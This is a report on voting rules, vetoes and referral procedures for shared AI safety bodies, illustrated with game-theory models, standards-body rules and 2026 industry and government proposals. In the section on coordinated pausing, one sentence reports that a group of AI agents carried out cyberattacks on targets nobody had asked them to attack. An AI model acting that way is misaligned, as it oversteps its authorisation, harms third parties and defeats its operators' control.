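# Vetoes and Referral Rules in Shared AI Safety Bodies

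## What happens when one member of a shared safety body objects?

In a shared safety body, several AI developers or several governments make safety decisions together, such as whether a member may release a new model or whether all members should pause training. Members will sometimes disagree, so they need to settle beforehand what a single member's objection does. Under an open veto, the objection blocks the proposal, and the objecting member does not have to prove anything. Under a referral rule, the objection sends the proposal for examination before the body votes on it.

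This question is now practical. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### Why rivals would decide together

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, compete for customers, staff and money. A developer that holds back a model for more testing bears the losses from the delay by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. But all developers share the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, and that each developer is tempted to cut corners because most of the losses would fall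 on its competitors.

Anthropic rewrote its own safety policy to address this problem. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument suits a company that wants to keep training, but people at its rivals make it too. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no lab can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*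 (Murphy, 2026) reported that in September Altman, of OpenAI, and Musk backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development.

Axios is generally too gloomy in calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between zero and one at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Each firm gains from its own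 progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance in step.

When the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold, their profits grow at the rate α − β if they race and g(α − β) if they move only as fast as the threshold ("pacing"). Both firms do at least as well by pacing when the hazard from racing, expressed as one constant rate, is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth they give up.

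Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the hazard is low, and that racing stops being an equilibrium (a pattern neither firm gains by abandoning alone) when the hazard is high. At intermediate hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two firms that would be better off pacing may keep racing because each expects the other to. A shared body is plausibly most useful in that middle range, where the members mainly need a way to settle on pacing together. In the model, pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their newest capabilities.

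In the model, both firms know how large the hazard is, but real developers disagree about this, and an objection in a safety body will often be a claim about the hazard's size. Competition also doesn't always make things worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

### Five developers and two proposals

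A hypothetical board has five members, all rival frontier developers, with one vote each. Proposal A would let one member release a new model. Proposal B would pause all training above an agreed capability level at all five companies.

Neither proposal is far from what people in the industry have suggested. Musk has argued that competitors should get early access to one another's models and review them before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body that would test frontier models before release (both described in Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Proposal B is close to Anthropic's position in *When AI builds itself*. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but thinks a pause by one lab alone would mostly change who the front-runner is.

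Suppose the board cannot agree on either proposal. The five companies have already agreed not to release a model without the board's consent, so the model in Proposal A stays unreleased. They have not agreed to any limit on training, so without Proposal B they can all keep training as before. The default outcome is what holds if the body adopts nothing. A permission proposal, such as Proposal A, would allow something that members may not do by default. A restriction proposal, such as Proposal B, would limit something that members may do by default.

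This difference is one of the most important things about a veto, because a single member can keep one model off the market by vetoing Proposal A, but keeps five training programmes running by vetoing Proposal B. People who think of the veto as the cautious choice are probably picturing something like Proposal A.

The members set the default themselves and can change it. Without the prior agreement on releases, the developer in Proposal A could go ahead, and a worried rival would have to propose a ban, which is a restriction proposal. A vote can also change the default. If the board adopts Proposal B with no end date, a later proposal to resume training is a permission proposal, and a single veto can prolong the pause indefinitely. If the pause instead lapses after six months, extending it is a restriction proposal, which a single veto can block. A developer that fears an indefinite pause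 has a reason to vote against the pause at the start, even if it thinks a short one would be wise. Anthropic's condition that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates is therefore partly about defaults.

### Majority, supermajority, unanimity and consensus

A majority rule adopts a proposal when more than half of the votes favour it. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, commonly two-thirds or three-quarters. Unanimity requires every vote. Each rule implies a blocking minority, the smallest group of votes that can defeat a proposal. If a body has n votes and needs q of them to adopt a proposal, the blocking minority is n − q + 1.

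| Rule, if all five members vote | Votes needed | Blocking minority | One member opposes Proposal A | One member opposes Proposal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 | 3 | The release goes ahead | The pause begins |
| Two-thirds or three-quarters | 4 | 2 | The release goes ahead | The pause begins |
| Unanimity | 5 | 1 | The model stays unreleased | Training continues |

An open veto gives the same results as strict unanimity when everyone votes, but an abstention defeats a proposal only under strict unanimity. Under an open veto, a member who is unsure can stay silent and let the proposal pass.

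Whether one objection can block consensus depends on how the body defines the term. In the World Trade Organization, consensus means that no member present formally objects, so one objection is enough to prevent it. The procedural rules shared by two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned (ISO/IEC, 2026). The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note to the definition adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. In a discussion of internet standards, Nottingham quotes a US government circular and an EU regulation that define consensus in much the same way.

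ISO/IEC leave the committee's leadership to judge, case by case, whether opposition is sustained and whether it comes from an important part of the interests concerned. This is workable with dozens of national members but awkward on a board of five developers, because each is a fifth of the membership and could reasonably call itself important. The chair would in effect decide whether a lone objector has a veto, so the five rivals would care a great deal about who the chair works for.

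### What a body can do with an objection

The simplest rule is to count the objection as one vote. The Open Group's *Guidance on Decision-Making* comes close to this for a standards body made up of companies. Each company has one vote, and approval requires 75 per cent of the votes, excluding abstentions. Chairs must first try to resolve objections, but any that remain count only as votes against.

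One objector can block a proposal even under a rule that gives no member a veto, if enough other members abstain. Under ISO/IEC rules, a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against, not counting abstentions. On a five-member board using this rule, a proposal passes with four votes to one. If two members abstain and the rest split two to one in favour, it fails because a third of the votes are against it.

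A body can also let the objection block the proposal outright, which is the open veto, or it can refer the proposal for examination. ISO/IEC use a limited form of referral. If two or more participating members disagree with the secretariat's plan for moving a committee draft forward, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting. If a final draft fails its vote, it goes back to the committee, which reconsiders it in light of the technical reasons given for the negative votes. In both cases the members review their own draft. Under a full referral rule, an examiner (a person, panel or institute) would test the objection and report to the body before the vote.

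The last option is to record the objection and proceed. ISO/IEC committee leaders do this when they find that the opposition does not come from an important part of the interests concerned. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed. Under the rules, sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", but the objector can appeal.

Standards bodies' procedures carry over fairly well to AI developers, but the stakes are less similar. When a proposed standard fails to pass, companies usually go on as before, so standards bodies have mostly dealt with cases like Proposal B. Their rules are a weaker guide to Proposal A, where failure leaves one particular company with a finished model it is not allowed to sell.

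### Vetoes that delay and vetoes that need reasons

Some vetoes only delay a proposal. In the British Parliament, the House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass them without its consent. On the board of five, a delaying veto might block a proposal for 60 days, or until four members vote to override it, which means adopting the proposal despite the objection. The effect of a delay also depends on the default outcome. A 60-day delay to Proposal A makes the model wait, while the same delay to Proposal B allows 60 more days of the training it was meant to stop, and some of the models may be finished by then.

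Other vetoes count only if the member gives reasons. If nobody may reject those reasons, any explanation is enough, and the rule differs little from an open veto. ISO/IEC go further, although they apply the requirement to ordinary negative votes. A "no" without any technical comment is not counted. If the comments are not clearly technical, the committee's manager contacts the member within two weeks of the close of the ballot, and a dispute they cannot settle goes to a management board. In the two-to-one vote above, a "no" without comments would not be counted, and the proposal would pass.

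A reasoned veto with a judge is similar to a referral rule, but the two differ when the objection is found to be sound. The reasoned veto then blocks the proposal, whereas under a referral rule the body still votes and may accept the risk that the examiner has confirmed.

### Raised, tested, resolved

Suppose engineers at one of the five companies believe that the model in Proposal A will help people make biological weapons if asked in a certain way. Three tests show how well a decision rule handles such a concern.

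Before the board can consider a concern, engineers have to tell their managers, and their company has to tell the board. The company may have reasons to keep quiet, such as wanting a favour from the developer whose model is in question. If the rules put objectors at a disadvantage or make objecting pointless, some concerns will go unraised.

The second question is whether anyone tests the objection. Someone with access to the model has to try the requests and check its responses. Neither an open veto nor a simple vote count requires this. Requiring technical reasons helps, but it favours concerns that a measurement can settle. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found that members of standards bodies have to argue their disagreements on technical grounds. Many doubted that such bodies could deal with a question as value-laden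 as fairness. The claim about weapons could be argued on technical grounds, but a claim that the world needs another year to prepare for the model would be hard to argue that way, even though it might be right.

The third question is whether the board resolves the concern, which means reaching a decision that members treat as settling the dispute while the decision still matters. A board can resolve a concern quickly and still be wrong about it. Time is the harder constraint for AI. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop, and Roberts and Ziosi heard that newcomers to committees sometimes reopened points the others had nearly agreed on. An 18-month dispute over Proposal A would amount to a refusal, whatever the board finally decided.

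## What do existing and planned AI bodies say about objections?

Public accounts of AI safety bodies describe in some detail who sits on them and what they test, but contain very little about what happens when members disagree. The fullest answer is in a proposal that nobody has adopted, and it mostly covers a developer that disputes a finding about its own model. Almost no rules cover a developer that thinks a rival's model is dangerous, as a member opposing Proposal A might.

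### Two bodies that already exist

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models. The Forum's *Our mission* describes an industry-supported non-profit with an operating board of representatives from the member organisations and an advisory board from across the wider AI field. An earlier statement, *Our purpose*, presents the Forum as one way for companies to discuss and act on safety together. Such a body can go for years without deciding what effect an objection has, because a company that dislikes a recommended practice can usually ignore it. It is unclear whether the operating board decides by majority or by consensus.

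Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board is a closer precedent for Proposal A. It was responsible for approving the most capable models before either company deployed them. If each company has one vote, the choice of voting rule makes no difference, because a majority of two is two and either company can block the other.

But a veto only works on proposals that reach the board. In 2024 The New York Times reported, citing former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine with the then-unreleased GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first disputed the account. If Kokotajlo was right, the board's decision rule made no difference, because nobody asked the board. A board of five could easily have the same problem with a small test in one country, because the developer might not think of it as a release.

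### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis published a plan for a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) summarise the plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Developers would submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

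The move from voluntary to compulsory review could change what happens by default when a developer disagrees with the findings. In the voluntary phase, the developer can release its model anyway. Once review is compulsory, much depends on whether a model has to pass the tests or only take them. If it has to pass, whoever controls the findings can keep it off the American market.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, sees rough agreement among recent proposals that models should have to meet set standards before deployment, but says the proposals do not explain who checks compliance or what happens when a developer contests a result. This is a large gap in a 30-day process. A second round of tests could easily take more than 30 days, and somebody would have to decide whether to delay deployment until the tests were finished.

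Hassabis has been clearer about board membership and funding. Thomas reports that he pictures winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, on the board. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that funding would "likely mostly come from industry".

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's idea. Nine days later The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

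*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's article, adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed a public-private regulator. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government got more involved. If the White House keeps to that position, a company that wants no regulation has an informal veto, because it can delay regulation by withholding its agreement.

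One news aggregator says the Authority launched in early October. No announcement from the three companies or report in a major outlet seems to support this, and according to the September reports, the launch would come at the end of the year at the earliest. As of early December 2026, the safest assumption is that the Authority is still only planned.

According to 李, the working group envisions the Authority supporting outside testing before deployment, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, spelling out how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made, and accrediting auditors. The group has not settled whether the Authority should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources.

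Most of these jobs involve writing new standards, so they resemble Proposal B. The standards for deciding which models need evaluation may be the most contentious, because they could apply to companies outside the founding group. The group does not expect to cover Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but could cover them later if their models cross the capability thresholds. It has not decided its membership rules, so some developers may be subject to standards they had no vote on. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has already accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel.

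No rule for disagreements has emerged, and Stan reports that the Authority's enforcement powers are also undecided. With three founders and one vote each, a majority rule would let any two outvote the third. The vote may have little effect in practice, since the outvoted company could carry on as before or leave.

FINRA membership is mandatory for brokers, its rules have the force of law, and a firm that loses a dispute can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are copying FINRA's structure without a supervisor like the SEC to hear appeals, so they would have to choose for themselves who makes the final decision in a dispute.

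### The White House Accord

Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, and the accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

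*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that each company should set up. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the problems they find get fixed.

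This gives people inside a company a way to raise concerns. An engineer worried about the model in Proposal A could go to the internal team, and the board committee would eventually have to deal with the concern. An engineer at a rival company has no such route. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", but the long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contain no procedure for disagreements at those meetings.

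The Accord also does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. If two companies' auditors reached opposite conclusions about the same kind of risk, nobody would have the job of deciding between them.

According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the administration and the companies met again on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

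Each company can meet all of these deadlines without agreeing on anything with the other five. That probably made the Accord easier to sign, but it also means the signatories have not yet had to show that they can decide a disputed question together. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without naming its members or explaining how it would work.

### Coordinated pausing, from 2023 to 2026

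An older proposal, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), involves no vote on whether to pause. It suggests that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities and agree in advance on what a failure would trigger. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, stop work on similar models, restrict access to any already on the market and hold back related research. The developer or a third party would then notify the other developers, who would pause their own similar work. They would resume only after analysing the dangerous capability, adding safeguards and reaching certain safety thresholds.

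A failed test at one company can stop similar work at all of them, and nobody can prevent the pause by voting against it. This is the opposite of Proposal B's position under an open veto.

The developers would still disagree about definitions. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a capability must be to count as a failure and which models count as similar. A developer that wants to keep training has a reason to argue that its model is different, and someone has to decide whether it is. Automatic triggers work best for claims that a test can settle, but testing was still at an early stage in 2023, and Alaga and Schuett knew of no evaluations for several of the capabilities that worried them.

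They described four versions of the scheme. The weakest relied on public pressure, and the strongest made the evaluations and pauses a legal requirement. In one of the two middle versions, developers would agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the other, a single auditor would test several developers' models, and all of those developers would pause if any model failed. The auditor version comes closest to a referral rule because an outsider tests the concern, although no vote follows.

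Alaga and Schuett think involving a third party might also ease the antitrust problem, which they regard as one of the main obstacles. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The same survey found little support for developers scrutinising one another's work.

No industry-wide scheme of this kind followed. Developers wrote separate safety policies, and Anthropic later dropped its unconditional commitment.

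*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) took up coordination again for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

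The essay proposes three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each developer gives embedded outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to on its own.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

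A decision rule would matter most at the second step. A limit on the rate of progress is a restriction proposal, so the developer keenest to move fast could use an open veto to hold out for a loose limit or block any limit. In outlining this step, Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, but does not say how to settle disagreements about the right pace.

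Over the next two months the companies slowed down separately. Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of a new model by at least six weeks, following delays at OpenAI, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is some evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down alone, though six weeks is much less than the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain.

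In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants Congress to set requirements for risk assessment, testing and speed. The Business Times reports proposals to let the government halt the development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

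Neither proposal requires the developers to agree with one another. The waiting period would apply to everyone, with no vote needed. A developer worried about a rival's model would have to persuade an official to use the halting power, and its competitors could not block the decision.

### Designs for the board

Thomas has the most detailed design for a supervised industry body. Independent governors, who have no material business relationship with an industry member, would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Member developers would elect the industry governors. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* would instead give each member firm a seat, alongside independent directors.

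Thomas argues that elections make it harder for one firm to push through rules that suit it, and that a seat for every firm would make the board too large to work well. Elections also mean that a developer without its own seat can't vote against a proposal itself and has to persuade a governor to do so. Thomas accepts that each founding developer might need its own seat for a transitional period, which would probably include the board's first important decisions.

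Thomas does not specify what majority the board would need to adopt a rule. The required majority would matter on a hypothetical AI board with seven independent and five industry governors, which fits Thomas's proportions.

| Rule, if everyone votes | FINRA's board (12 public, 10 industry) | AI board (7 independent, 5 industry) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12 votes to adopt, 11 to block | 7 votes to adopt, 6 to block |
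| Two-thirds | 15 votes to adopt, 8 to block | 8 votes to adopt, 5 to block |
| Three-quarters | 17 votes to adopt, 6 to block | 9 votes to adopt, 4 to block |

If adopting a rule takes a simple majority, the independents on either board can adopt it without any industry votes. If it takes two-thirds, the five industry governors on the AI board can block it by all voting against it, and if it takes three-quarters, four of them are enough. A single developer has at most one vote, so it cannot block a rule under any of these thresholds.

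Industry would have more power over the choice of independent governors. In Thomas's design, a candidate needs majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. On the AI board, three of the five industry governors could therefore reject any candidate. This should keep out people the industry does not respect, as Thomas intends, but it would also let the industry leave seats empty. If three independents' terms ended and the industry governors refused every replacement, the independents would lose their majority, unless the rules kept outgoing governors in office until they were replaced.

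Every rule would need the supervising agency's approval. The agency could also ask the body to propose a rule on a topic by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. A company that blocks a testing standard in the voluntary Authority keeps its current practices, but under Thomas's design it risks a government-written standard that it may like even less. This seems one of the best ways to discourage obstruction, if the agency is willing and able to act.

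Nguyen and colleagues have less confidence in the make-up of a board. They cite concerns that the conflicts of interest of FINRA's public governors can shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities. In their design, separate organisations would write the safety specifications, build the testing tools and run the evaluations, and AI companies would not fund the specifications. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, which might raise concerns, such as privacy, that developers have little reason to raise.

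The proposal has no rule for objections, although the body would probably face many. It says there is no settled science of frontier assessment and calls for the body to state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. A developer whose model does badly on a provisional test will find it easy to dispute the result.

Thomas does have a procedure for that argument. If enforcement staff find a possible violation and the developer contests it, the two sides first try to agree on a remedy. In the rare cases where they cannot, the dispute goes to formal adjudication. The developer could then appeal to the board, to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. This resembles a referral rule, because staff examine the facts before the board decides. The process could take a long time, and Thomas sets no time limits. If a model had failed its tests before deployment,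 the developer would bear the delay, because models would have to pass to be deployed.

The procedure starts only when staff find against a developer. If the model in Proposal A passed its tests and a rival still believed it was dangerous, the rival would have no finding to contest. Its best route might be a standing committee of safety officers whom the developers would designate. Thomas models this on an electricity industry committee that can report new risks directly to its board, but does not specify what the board would have to do in response to a warning.

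## What does an open veto do among competing developers?

An open veto gives a worried rival a power that existing AI bodies mostly lack. But it can block both the release in Proposal A and the pause in Proposal B, so it tends to make a board strict about releases and lax about training, even if its members worry equally about both.

### When a proposal can pass

The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the standard account of vetoes in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or group that must agree before a change can happen, so a proposal passes only if every veto player prefers it to the default outcome. Tsebelis wrote mainly about governments, where the veto players are presidents, parliamentary chambers and coalition parties, but the logic applies to companies too.

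Suppose the five developers would ideally pause training for 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 months, and each prefers whichever outcome is closer to its ideal. The default is no pause. The developer that wants two months would accept three, because three is closer to its ideal than no pause, but it would reject five. In general, each developer accepts any pause shorter than twice its ideal. Under an open veto, the board can therefore adopt only pauses shorter than four months. If four votes are enough, the limit rises to eight months, and under majority rule it rises to twelve.

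Adding a veto player either makes change harder or has no effect. If a sixth developer joins whose ideal pause is five months, the limit under the open veto stays at four months. If the newcomer's ideal is one month, the limit falls to two, and if it wants no pause, nothing can pass. The number of vetoes on an AI board therefore matters less than how far apart the veto holders' aims are.

Tsebelis also stresses the power of whoever writes the proposal. If the developer that wants a year's pause writes Proposal B, it can get almost twelve months under majority rule but less than four under an open veto. An open veto therefore benefits a developer that expects its rivals to control the agenda.

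### Strict about releases, lax about training

The five developers might also differ in how much risk they accept. Suppose they agree on the probability that a release or a training run will cause a serious accident, but one tolerates at most 1 per cent and the others at most 2, 3, 5 and 10 per cent. Each votes to release a model if the risk is within its limit, and to pause training if the risk of continuing is above it.

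| Votes needed | The board allows a release if the risk is | The board pauses training if the risk is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 per cent or less | above 3 per cent |
| 4 of 5 | 2 per cent or less | above 5 per cent |
| 5 of 5, or an open veto | 1 per cent or less | above 10 per cent |

Majority rule applies the middle developer's standard to both proposals. An open veto gives the most cautious developer control over releases and the most risk-tolerant developer control over pauses. At a risk of 6 per cent, a board with an open veto would refuse the release but let training continue, although four of the five developers consider that risk too high for either.

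Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the same effect among governments. If every government in a group must approve each new safety rule, the one that tolerates the most risk largely determines how much risk the whole group accepts. Adding governments generally makes this worse, because a larger group is more likely to include one that tolerates a lot of risk.

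Real developers would consider their commercial interests as well as risk when they vote. Four of the five companies could lose customers if the fifth releases a better model, so one of them may want to block Proposal A even if the model is harmless. But each company will soon want permission to release a model of its own, and fear of retaliation could lead the board to approve almost every release, including some that members privately think are dangerous. A developer with nothing ready to release has the least to fear from retaliation and is probably the most likely to object.

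Proposal B would pause training above an agreed capability level. This would hurt the developer nearest that level most, while the others could keep training until they caught up. The leader would then have the strongest commercial reason to veto the pause, and it is also the developer whose training is most important to stop.

### What a member can get for its consent

Besides voting yes or no, a veto holder can ask for something in return for its consent. Suppose four developers would each gain 5 units from a pause and the fifth would lose 4. The fifth has a reason to veto, although the five together would gain 16. The other four could compensate it with anything worth between 4 and 20 units, even something unrelated to safety, such as cheap access to computing power or the end of a lawsuit.

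Bargaining can therefore save a proposal that a simple vote would defeat, but it also encourages members to exaggerate their objections. The fifth developer can pretend to oppose the pause even if it would gain from it, and the others may find it hard to tell. With two such holdouts, the deal can fail. If each demands 12 units and the three supporters gain only 15 in total, the supporters would rather have no pause.

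The side that loses less by waiting usually gets the better deal. In a model the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two people take turns proposing how to divide a gain. If each round of delay reduces the value of a share to a fraction a of what it was for the first proposer, and to a fraction b for the second, the first proposer gets (1 − b)/(1 − ab) of the total.

Suppose the developer in Proposal A makes the first offer. If it loses 5 per cent a week to delay and the objector loses 1 per cent, the developer keeps only about 17 per cent of the gain. If both lose 1 per cent a week, the developer keeps about half. The exact shares mean little, because the bargaining model assumes that both sides know these figures and can divide the gain freely. But a company with a finished AI model is in a weak position against a rival with nothing to release.

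The worst outcome for safety is that a member trades away a sound objection. A developer that believes the model in Proposal A is dangerous could drop its objection in return for a favour. Both companies would be better off, but people outside the board would bear much of the risk. An open veto allows this because the member that objected can withdraw its objection without anyone else having to examine it.

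### Vetoes hidden in voting weights

A body's voting threshold can give some members a veto even if its rules don't use the word. When a proposal needs k of n votes, the blocking minority is n − k + 1, not n − k as Aarne and Petrie write. If a proposal needs 75 of 100 votes, 25 opponents still leave the 75 it needs, so blocking it takes 26.

This matters most when members have different numbers of votes. Suppose the five developers divide 100 votes according to their computing power and get 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10. If a proposal needs 75 votes, it takes 26 to block, so only the largest developer has a veto. Raising the requirement to 76 gives the second-largest a veto too, while lowering it to 70 leaves no single developer with one. A negotiator who overlooked this could give away a veto by agreeing to a small change in the requirement.

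Weights tied to computing power would also change as companies built data centres. Under the 75-vote rule, the second-largest developer would gain a veto once its share reached 26, without any change to the rules. The United States has long had a veto of this kind in the International Monetary Fund, where it holds about 16.5 per cent of the votes and the most important decisions need 85 per cent.

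A voting threshold can also give a group a hidden veto. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to advance, so 41 senators can stop one. On 30 September 2026, a bill on the energy costs of data centres failed with 57 votes in favour and 43 against, according to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). It had passed the House of Representatives by 417 to 3. On an AI board, two developers with a major investor in common could form a blocking group, even if neither had many votes alone.

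### Why a developer might insist on a veto

The best argument for vetoes is that a majority of rivals can write rules that hurt a minority. In a body of five, three developers could ban training above a capability level that only the other two had reached, and call it a safety measure. Aarne and Petrie worry that a controlling group of states could similarly slow down a type of chip or model that one country mainly uses, or try to make a leading country share its technology. They expect major states to demand a veto for this reason.

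James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic economic argument for unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Under any voting rule, a member may be harmed by other members' decisions and must spend time and effort reaching agreement. Requiring more votes reduces the harm but increases the time and effort. Unanimity eliminates the harm because each member can refuse any decision that would hurt it.

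However, a veto protects a developer only from the board's decisions, not from what rivals do when the board adopts nothing. A company worried about everyone else's training gets very little from a veto over Proposal B, since it wants that proposal to pass.

Vetoes can also make developers more willing to join a body and submit their releases to its board, because they know the other members can't force new obligations on them. This argument is weaker for a voluntary body, because an outvoted member can leave, and much stronger if a government makes the body's rules compulsory, as Hassabis envisages for testing in his plan.

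A shared body can win over reluctant members without offering them a veto. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states may accept supermajority voting if they are unsure enough whether they would be outvoted. They add that some may even want a supermajority to have power over a single state, to keep that state from becoming too powerful. AI developers only a few months apart might well be this unsure, since today's leader could be in third place next year. If so, they would find it easier to give up vetoes before one company pulls far ahead.

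The last argument is about steps that nobody can undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and the developer can't get them back, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later. Requiring everyone's consent before such a step seems sensible, provided the board can tell which steps are irreversible. Aarne and Petrie mention a much broader version, in which frontier AI research would need the consent of all major stakeholders because it might endanger all of humanity. That would require a default of no research, which is very far from the situation today.

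### Does advice without a veto fail?

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that ethics reviews without the power to block anything cannot keep AI research out of harmful military use. They want universities, funders and professional bodies to set up vetoes over the transfer and deployment of research. Only triggers defined in advance, such as a credible risk of military integration or a breach of international law, would justify a veto, so these would not be open vetoes. The people affected could appeal.

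They give three reasons why advice fails. Responsibility is spread across so many people that each can blame someone else. Institutions that turn down military money lose ground to those that take it. And a well-documented review can make people feel that they have dealt with a problem when they have changed nothing. All three could easily happen on a board of developers that only gave advice.

An appendix puts the argument into a small model. In a chain of n institutions, the fraction of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(n − 1)/n, where α is the probability that each additional institution coordinates with the rest. With the model's default values of six institutions and α = 0.95, this is about 13 per cent. Each institution then chooses a level of restraint r between zero and one to maximise

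β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

Here r̄ is the average restraint of an institution's competitors, β is the advantage from military work, γ is the reputational reward for restraint and κ is the cost of restraint. If all institutions choose the same level of restraint, the solution is r = γ/(2κ + β), which is 0.15 with the default values. In the model, the share of harm prevented is enforceability times restraint times the thoroughness of ethics reviews. Even perfectly thorough reviews would prevent only about 2 per cent of harm.

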